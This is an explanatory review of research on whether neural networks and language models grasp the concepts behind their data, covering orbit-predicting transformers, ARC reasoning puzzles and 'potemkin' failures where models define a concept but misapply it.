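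The comparison was also uneven. The force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but the network could not infer that mass from positions because it has almost no effect on the planet's path. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements carry information about both masses. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong.

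### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail to predict forces because of something peculiar to that task, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test. It measures a network's inductive bias, meaning the kind of pattern it tends to learn when many patterns fit the few examples it is given. They call the test an inductive bias probe, but it works quite differently from the probes researchers used on the chess networks.

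The test starts from a theory and its state, the facts that determine what happens next according to the theory. For Newton's theory these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers invent a quantity that depends only on the state, calculate it for 100 examples, and fine-tune a copy of the network on them. The copy then predicts the quantity for new inputs. They repeat this with 100 invented quantities, using a fresh copy each time. For any two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, they calculate

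S(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average over D of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²

where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on the set of examples D. The score is zero if every copy gives the two inputs the same prediction, and falls as the predictions diverge. Finally, the researchers calculate the same scores for a simple model that receives the state directly. No single prediction is right or wrong, since 100 examples do not settle the answer. But a network that generalizes from the state should treat two inputs as alike whenever the simple model does.

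The orbit network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states. The network trained on pairs of bodies also did poorly, even on an easier version of the test.

Vafa and colleagues also tried the method on two simpler worlds. One was a line of up to five positions, where each move was a step left, a step right or staying put. The other was the board game Othello, in which players place discs to capture their opponent's. The networks learned only from lists of moves and were never shown the line or the board. The table gives one score for treating sequences that lead to the same state alike, and another for distinguishing sequences that lead to different states. An uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. An LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running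 memory.

| Network | Line of five: same state | Line of five: different states | Othello: same board | Othello: different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Both trained networks almost always chose legal moves. But learning to predict Othello moves did not make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. It was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, scoring 0.46 at distinguishing those pairs and 0.63 for the others. This makes sense because choosing a legal move requires no information about the board beyond which moves are legal.

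Even so, the transformer had learned a good deal about Othello boards. When the researchers trained it to judge which colour had more discs, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without the earlier training. Networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe tended to do better on this task, but the correlation was only about 0.5. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing about the state.

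Three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took a smaller version of the force test. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. An agent asked to find a law can do better. In one simulated world in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a language-model agent found that gravity weakened in proportion to distance instead of its square, but missed a constant northward push on everything.

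### Whether the task required a force

The original training did not require the network to calculate a force. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu compares the network to a person who predicts the flight of a ball by continuing its curve, without solving Newton's equations. Several models of the world can fit one task equally well, and Liu thinks the transformer had learned Kepler's model. Vafa draws the same contrast in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, but emphasizes Newton's "ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks".

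In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that would make a transformer represent forces. They identified the 7,000 bins as one obstacle. Each bin starts with a random code, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a simple probe recovered the coordinates from the learned codes with an R² of only 0.86. Such imprecise coordinates would make it hard for a network to calculate distances, let alone forces.

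The researchers replaced the bins with ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up as the network predicted each position from its own earlier predictions, and the predicted orbit sometimes ran into the Sun. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely prevented this. The network then predicted more accurately than the best version with bins, but it still did not represent forces precisely.

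What made the difference was how many past positions the network could use. If x(t) is a planet's position and A(t) its acceleration, then over a short time step Δt

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + Δt² A(t)

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last adds the effect of gravity. A network that sees only two positions has to compute this effect itself. A network that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and predict the next position along it. Liu and colleagues trained both kinds of network and used simple probes to read forces and the dimensions of the ellipse from their activity.

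| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse | Long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

The network with the better representation of force predicted orbits less accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Accurate prediction therefore does not show that a model has the theoretical concept behind its data. Someone who chose between these two networks by accuracy would pick the one that relied on Kepler's geometry.

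Rearranging the equation gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a probe might recover the direction of the force from any network that predicts accurately and retains the last two positions. A simple probe could not get the strength of the force this way, but Liu and colleagues could read the strength too. A larger limitation is that all their stars had the same mass, and two positions are enough only in that case. The stars in the original experiment ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and a network needs at least a third position to work out how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the two-position network could use its forces in a new task.

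### Forces in new tasks

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, ran such a test on transformers about as large as the original. They gave some of them each planet's position relative to its star. Others also had to learn to predict how their own representation of a planet would change as the planet moved. The researchers then fine-tuned every network on 25 forces per orbit and compared the directions of its predicted forces with the true ones at 424 other points. The table gives the average cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The last two columns show results for changed orbits, without further fine-tuning.

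| Training | Original orbits | Eccentricity 0.45 | Star's mass doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Positions and forces | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Relative positions | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Relative positions and added goal | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The added goal helped, and the improvement carried over to the changed orbits. But the correct arrow just points at the star, and an arrow with a cosine of 0.54 is 57 degrees off. The results also come from only one training run per network. When Christou and colleagues instead froze the relative-position networks and used a simple probe to read acceleration, the probe did barely better than a constant guess, with or without the added goal.

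Oddly, networks that predicted forces throughout their original training did worse than those that did not. Training networks to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut the average error in forecast positions from 1.08 to 0.14 (in squared Earth–Sun distances), but again the better forecasts came with almost no change in the force directions.

Networks recover the law of gravitation more reliably when more of the relevant physics is built into their design. A graph network represents each body separately and calculates a "message" for each pair of bodies. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), these messages can be read as forces, and symbolic regression can turn them into a formula. Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation this way in 2023, using a network with his laws of motion built in. The designers had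 already specified that bodies act on each other in pairs, so the network had to learn only how strongly each pair interacts.

Such knowledge may not extend to combinations of forces. In *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026), several kinds of network, including a graph network and a transformer, accurately modelled groups of bodies subject to one kind of force. Their errors rose substantially when two or more kinds acted together, whereas a physicist who knew each force separately could add them. One new design kept its errors low.

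The best evidence that prediction alone can teach a physical law comes from video models. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six of these models to show how a hanging object swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling, with no separate training penalty for breaking physical laws. Wide swings take slightly longer than narrow ones, an effect that accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training data. Yet when the object started from an angle of 60 degrees, five of the six models followed its true motion after seeing two seconds of it, so they had evidently learned more than the most obvious pattern in their data. But the models had also trained on swinging objects. Newton's law applies to both the Moon and a falling apple, and none of these experiments tested a network on a change of subject that large.

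## Visual puzzles about abstract rules

The networks that predicted orbits were trained on millions of examples that all followed the same physical laws. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, every puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, one before a change and one after. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell correct. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only knowledge that people are born with or learn very early, such as what an object is, how to compare small numbers, and what it means for one thing to be inside another.

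### A worked example

Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a number for each colour. The item below is invented but based on a real puzzle. Each input is a single row, and each output is a single cell.

| | Input | As text | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue, red, green | 1 2 3 | red (2) |
| Example 2 | blue, blue, green, yellow, yellow | 1 1 3 4 4 | green (3) |
| Example 3 | magenta, yellow, red | 6 4 2 | yellow (4) |
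| Test | red, green, cyan | 2 3 8 | ? |

The intended rule is to output the colour in the middle, so the answer is green. Another rule that fits the examples is to take the numbers that occur least often and output the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. In the second example, only 3 occurs once. In the first and third, every number occurs once, and the second smallest is 2 in the first and 4 in the third. For the test row, this rule gives 3, which is also green. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 stated this rule for the real puzzle and got the right answer.

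The rules give different answers for the row green, blue, red (3 1 2). The middle colour is blue, but the second smallest number is 2, which stands for red. The order of the numbers is a surface statistic, since they only name the colours, and a person looking at coloured squares could not know that red is "smaller" than green. Yet a rule based on that order fits all three examples, just as "grue" fits every emerald examined so far.

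### How networks passed RAVEN without the question

RAVEN, an earlier test of abstract reasoning, had a simpler flaw. It is modeled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s in which the test-taker chooses which of several options completes a pattern of figures with one missing. Training a network takes far more problems than the original test contains, so researchers wrote a program to generate them. Some networks exceeded human accuracy on RAVEN. Melanie Mitchell, one of the creators of the analogy program Copycat, told VentureBeat that she and her colleagues had found that one high-scoring network could pick the right answer from the options alone.

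The right answer could be worked out from the options alone, because the program made each wrong option by changing a feature of the right one. Suppose the options are a large black square, a small black square, a large grey square and a large black circle. Most are large, most are black and most are square, and only the right answer, the large black square, has all three features.

ARC rules out this shortcut because it has no answer options. A solver could still get one puzzle right by another shortcut, so *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presents ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, with three test grids per puzzle. For the concept of sameness, the solver must keep only objects of the same shape in one puzzle, keep lines that point the same way in another, and compare two halves of a grid in a third. A trick that works for one puzzle is unlikely to work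 for the rest. With three attempts per grid, people averaged at least 83% on every concept, while GPT-4 scored no higher than 33% on any.

### Stated rules compared with answers

By 2025 the best models matched people on these puzzles. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had three models state a rule with each answer, to find out whether the models were using the same rules as people. The models attempted all 480 test grids, once as text and once as images. The researchers then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit. They compared the models' rules with rules that people had written in the 2023 study.

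The table gives results for models that could also write and run computer code. The last three columns are percentages of the correct answers. The human figures leave out the 19% of rules that were missing or too unclear to classify.

| Solver and format | Correct answers (%) | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, images | 73.0 | 91.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
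| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 |

Without code, the models did slightly better on text (77.1%, 60.2% and 66.0%, in the same order) and worse on images (5.6%, 5.2% and 4.2%).

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 answered about as many items correctly as people did, but over a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule that did not capture the intended concept. Some of these rules used the order of the numbers that stood for colours. In a puzzle about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This rule fails on stacks where more of the bottom shape is visible.

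Accuracy can also underestimate how often a solver knows the intended rule, because the solver may fail to apply it. Across its right and wrong answers, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of image items but answered only 29% correctly. For text items, it stated the rule about 57% of the time and answered 76% correctly. Gemini also stated the rule more often than it answered correctly for images (24% against 6%), but less often for text (46% against 60%). Claude stated the rule more often than it answered correctly in both formats, though by only two or three points for text.

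The image scores are low largely because the models misread the pictures. A model that counts eleven rows instead of twelve will draw the wrong grid even if it has inferred the right rule. Beger and colleagues found such perceptual mistakes in 49% of o3's image items and 77% of Gemini's.

The rule a model stated matched the grid it drew in over 90% of cases, though a stated rule is not a direct record of how the model reached its answer. When the researchers ran 48 items three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the items, so the percentages describe tendencies rather than fixed strategies.

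A larger weakness of the comparison with people is that they saw only coloured grids. They might also have noticed numerical patterns if they had been given rows of numbers, and Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that high scores on the text version had led others to credit models with humanlike abstraction, and the stated rules do weaken that inference.

They also replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&", which leaves every puzzle's rule unchanged. On the original ARC puzzles, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later model, from about 79% to 65%, so part of its success depended on the notation. It may have been relying on numerical patterns, or it may just have had more practice at reading grids of digits.

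### Where the scores stand

Chollet's original test is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% and 93.8%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score depends on how many moves the player needs. If a fairly typical successful person finishes a level in h moves and the system takes a moves, the system scores

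min(1.15, h/a)²

for that level. Ten times as many moves as the person would earn 1%, and the testers stop a run after five times as many. Later levels count for more. A system that finished only the first of five levels in every game, at five times the human number of moves, would score about 0.3%. When the test appeared in March 2026, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person completes them all.

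Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on an adapted setup, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as preserving the model's reasoning from one move to the next. On the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, Astra scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

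The gap between setups probably reflects memory more than abstraction. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier model rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the adapted setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup, but a model that kept its reasoning solved all six levels. People also remember why they made their last move, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with human players.

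These results refute the claim that such systems cannot solve novel abstract tasks. Developers cannot see the private games used for scoring, and those games share few mechanics with the public ones. Scores on the older tests are weaker evidence that systems can solve novel tasks. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps ones that other models generated. It cites Gemini 3's reasoning about one puzzle, which included "Green (3)" although the model had not been given the colour for each number.

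However, a perfect score doesn't show which rule a system used. Later levels of a game build on earlier ones, so a rule that worked by coincidence would soon fail. This makes shortcuts like the one about colour numbers less likely, but a system can still get through a whole game with a different rule from the one a person would use. Identifying that rule requires a different kind of test.

### Tests of how models use rules

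Several studies from 2026 have run such tests, though on older or smaller models than the current leaders. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five models to use each puzzle's rule in five ways: write a program for it, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. On 400 public ARC puzzles, the models gave the right answer in the usual format for 63–89% of puzzles but passed all five tests for only 21–58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five for 1–8%.

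Much of this drop is expected when a model has to pass five tests in a row. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five 44% of the time. A better comparison used 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% when given one test five times. Without the test that asks for a new example, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. So the model was unreliable, but there is little sign that it had particular trouble applying the same rule in different ways.

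Beger, Yi and Mitchell put more weight on contradictions. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its answer was consistent with its own program only 21% of the time. This is not very surprising, since a correct program will rarely be consistent with a wrong answer. Each test also took place in a separate conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing its program, which a person would normally remember. No comparison group of people took the five tests.

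Another way to test whether a solver has grasped a rule is to have it apply the rule several times. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tried, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If it had either understood each rule and applied it perfectly or missed it altogether, these three figures would be the same. Careless slips explain some of the difference, because a solver that knew every rule but got one grid in ten wrong at random would complete only 35% of the puzzles. The model did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and poorly on those about same and different (36%), a relation that pigeons and convolutional networks had also struggled with.

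Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's representations of the puzzles. In one middle layer, two puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, were closer together than two that required different ones 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the 16 concepts the puzzles were designed around, the figure was 65%. The grouping by operation was almost as strong when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, so it did not rest mainly on the visual features they measured. The model had therefore picked up something abstract, but it matched the operations better than the designers' concepts. The researchers did not test whether the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

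In a much smaller network, researchers can separate finding a rule from carrying it out. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (Deliège, Beger and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with a list of 512 numbers for each puzzle, meant to represent the puzzle's rule. The researchers froze the rest of the network and adjusted only this list until the network reproduced the examples. For 15 simple rules, such as moving a square one cell left or enlarging it, a probe could then identify the rule from the list every time. With rules that moved a square by various distances, the network could handle new combinations within its training range but not beyond it. A person who understands "move it three cells to the right" can also move it six, so the network's concept of movement was superficial on this test of transfer.

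People use superficial rules too. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers, for which the earlier human data contained no stated rules. They started with a program that solves a puzzle correctly, had a language model suggest small changes, and kept any changed program that produced the wrong answer someone had given. The programs they kept accounted for about half of people's errors and 51–63% of the errors made by two language models.

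In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Choosing the wrong feature was the most common kind of error for both people and models. The method starts from the correct program, so it favours rules close to the correct one. It also does not explain the half of human errors that it could not reproduce.

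For the model settings more accurate than people, a classifier given the reconstructed programs could barely tell human errors from machine ones. But different puzzles were hard for people and for models. Their success rates across 400 puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. If models searched for rules as people do, they would probably fail on more of the same puzzles.

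## Language models that define a concept and then misapply it

A language model can state a rule correctly and then break it. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of a poem's third line and chose "soft", although the first line ended in "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it said they do not.

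In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use the term "potemkin" for a failure in which a model defines a concept and then misapplies it. They argue that these failures undermine the practice of judging language models by exams written for people. The term refers to Potemkin villages, which had false fronts and to which Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier compared image classifiers.

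### Why a short exam can test a person

Teachers ask only a few questions about a concept in an exam, yet they take a good score as a sign that the student could answer many others. Mancoridis and colleagues think this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake. Teachers do find recurring mistakes of this kind. In *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops*, Eckert and Kautz (2026) classify beginners' misunderstandings of these two basic parts of programming.

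The formal version starts with all the strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation f gives each string a 1 if it accepts the string as valid and a 0 if it does not. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people actually hold, right or wrong. A keystone is a smallest set S of strings such that

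if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must have the correct interpretation. Suppose there are only two questions about haikus and three interpretations, one of which no person holds.

| Interpretation | Is "lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" a valid definition? | Is a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 6 syllables a haiku? |
|---|---|---|
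| Correct | 1 | 0 |
| A person's misreading (5, 8 and 5) | 0 | 0 |
| A model's misreading (accepts the definition, and any three short lines) | 1 | 1 |

For people, the first question is a keystone by itself, because they answer it correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly. The model's misreading also gives the right answer, so a right answer from the model doesn't show that it understands the concept. A model with this misreading has potemkin understanding, meaning that it answers a keystone correctly without having the correct interpretation. Asking both questions would reveal this particular misreading. But nobody has a list of all the ways a language model can misread a concept, so nobody knows how many questions would be enough to rule them out.

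Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models can hold the same interpretations as people. The tests would be valid even if models could misread a concept in only some of the ways people do. Even if models misread it in other ways, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But the score can't guarantee success at a different task that uses the same concepts.

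### Tests calibrated on people

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one test to two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a human psychological test to a language model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Before comparing two groups, researchers need evidence of measurement invariance:

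F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the trait the test is supposed to measure, g is the group, and F is the distribution of answers. The equation requires respondents with the same level y of the trait to have the same average answers, and the same variation in their answers, whichever group they belong to.

A respondent can get a human-looking score on a personality questionnaire without having the trait it measures. Suppose a questionnaire asks for agreement from 1 to 5 with "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet", and reverses the second answer before averaging. A respondent who answers 4 to both gets 4 and 2, an average of 3. That is within the range of averages for five personality traits in one large human sample, 2.89 to 3.66. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes three language models that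 agreed with opposite statements in this way.

Exams are less open to this trick, because a difficult question is hard to answer correctly by habit. But exams still rely on assumptions about the people taking them, and Chollet wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that these assumptions are hard to enforce for machines. One can partly check whether models and people find the same questions hard. Earlier studies reviewed in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that the order of difficulty for models is often much like the order for people, but that the match varies widely between subjects and tests. So the interpretations of models and people probably overlap only partly.

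### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone and then tested whether models could use the concept. They chose 32 concepts:

- 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the analogy
- 9 ideas from game theory, such as strict dominance, where one strategy beats the others whatever the opponent does
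- 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it

Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined every concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct.

In the classification task, a model decided whether an example fitted the concept. The literary examples included recent competition poems, published too late to be in the models' training data. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view counted as correct.

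In the generation task, a model had to produce a new example that met extra conditions. It might have to write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", or, in game theory, fill a three-by-three table of payoffs without repeating a number. For the biases, it had to illustrate two and avoid a third. In the editing task, a model changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with missing words.

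The failure rate is the share of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, the paper doubles this share so that guessing scores 1. The table shows the share without doubling, as a percentage. Its last three rows are averages over the seven models.

| | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
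| Claude 3.5 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

Mancoridis and colleagues report that GPT-4o correctly stated that the combined length of any two sides of a triangle must be greater than the third side, then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any number between 5 and 9 would have been correct. It also defined an uncle as the brother of a nephew's parent, then misjudged whether a family of two brothers, their sister, their mother and one brother's wife contained an uncle and a nephew. The correct answer was no, because nobody in the family has a nephew.

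The generation figures are harder to interpret because they are based on one answer per model and concept, and graders checked the extra conditions as well as the concept. A model could fail for repeating a number in an otherwise correct zero-sum game. Failures were most common in game theory, where many conditions were numerical, and least common for the biases, where the conditions were about the concepts themselves. Classification gives clearer evidence because it has no extra conditions, although reasonable judges could disagree about the Reddit posts. Without those posts, models misclassified roughly a quarter of the examples of concepts they could define.

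### Models judging their own examples

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, like the person who thinks haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern. Or it might apply the concept one way when writing and another way when judging. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, the same model judged whether each one fit the concept.

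GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers on 32% of the items and Claude 3.5 on 30.5%. Random answers would be inconsistent on 50%. On game theory, Claude 3.5 did no better than random. The other seven models were inconsistent on between 1.5% and 9.5% of the items. o3-mini (1.5%) and DeepSeek-R1 (2%), which both work through a problem at length before answering, were the most consistent.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that incoherence explains many potemkins. That fits GPT-4o but not DeepSeek-R1, which was almost always consistent with itself and still failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. DeepSeek-R1 may have consistently misunderstood the concepts, or it may have understood them but failed to meet the tasks' extra conditions, which the self-judging test left out.

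A further test used questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, rather than a chosen list of concepts. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and write a subtly wrong version of each answer. It then graded all the answers. In 31% of cases, it marked its original answer wrong or the subtly wrong version right. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about how two people would be related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they would be third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

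Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But some of the 31% may not reflect misunderstanding. If a model tries to introduce an error but leaves the answer correct, grading it as correct still counts as a failure. Subtle errors are also easy to overlook, which may be why o3-mini had a rate of 33% here despite agreeing with itself so well about its own examples.

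### The missing human comparison

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers about the rhyme. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, replies that students memorize definitions all the time without being able to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* likewise notes that academic exams don't always reflect what students can do. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) discusses learners who mistakenly believe they have understood a clear explanation.

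This objection concerns the formal definition, under which a correct definition of a haiku is a keystone only if everyone who can give it also classifies haikus correctly. If some people can define a haiku but misclassify examples, the definition isn't a keystone, and a model that does the same has made a mistake that people also make. The study chose examples of errors that people seemed unlikely to make, but it did not test people on the tasks. The LessWrong critic guesses that people would fail less than 20 to 30% of the time, which seems likely for triangles and uncles but much less obvious for a term like "synesis" or a table of payoffs with several numerical conditions.

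The researchers also tested a stricter keystone, a simulated exam that required a correct definition and several correct classifications. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then got ten more classifications right. With no classifications in the exam, 19% met this standard, and with four, 40% did. They call this a modest gain, but occasional slips are enough to miss ten correct answers in a row, as with the visual puzzles that had ten test grids each.

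The formal definition also has no place for slips, because an interpretation assigns every string a fixed answer. A person who knows exactly what a haiku is can still miscount syllables. Language models learn mostly from written text, which makes syllables and rhymes harder for them to identify, even when they can define them. But this could explain errors on only a few of the concepts, and none in game theory. Asking each question several times would help to separate slips from misreadings, since a misreading should produce the same wrong answer each time.

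The LessWrong post also objects that doubling the scores makes the failures look larger. This is fair for classification, where a score of 0.55 means that 27.5% of answers were wrong. But the post also halves the generation and editing rates, which the paper had not doubled, so it understates those rates.

Ambiguous items are another possible source of error, especially among the Reddit posts. They greatly affected the results of a different test of whether models reason, which added apparently irrelevant details to arithmetic problems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated that test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer Claude models. Accuracy again dropped sharply, but the drop was far smaller without the problems where the added detail might reasonably have affected the answer.

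None of this accounts for the errors with the uncle and the triangle. Definitions of a haiku appear many times in a model's training text, while a poem written after training is a new case. A model that can define a haiku but fails on the new poem is mimicking the concept, at least in part. The size of the gap between defining and using a concept remains uncertain, as does how much larger it is in models than in people. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends asking which tasks a system performs reliably. These seven models defined concepts reliably but did not use them reliably.

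### Whether the gap persists in newer models

Newer models have since replaced all seven, and later studies have looked for similar gaps with other tasks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models name what someone knows or believes with how well they apply that information. For example, anyone who recognizes that a shopper can't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour should also predict that she will buy it. On one set of questions, a Llama model named the mental state correctly 99.4% of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5% of the time. Across models, the gap on that set ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. On another set it was at most 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at applying than at naming. This variation between question sets suggests that language models don't have a general inability to use what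 they can state.

Comparing an older and a newer model on the same task gives more direct evidence. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two OpenAI models as sellers choosing where to set up in a market. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only 1 of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini carried one out in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the condition. In its best condition, it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, which the paper treats as closing the gap. However, the paper also reports a gap of 14.8% in that condition, apparently because the model sometimes described the right strategy without following it and sometimes followed it without describing it. The improvement is some evidence that the gap is not a fixed limit, but it comes from only two small models and one game.

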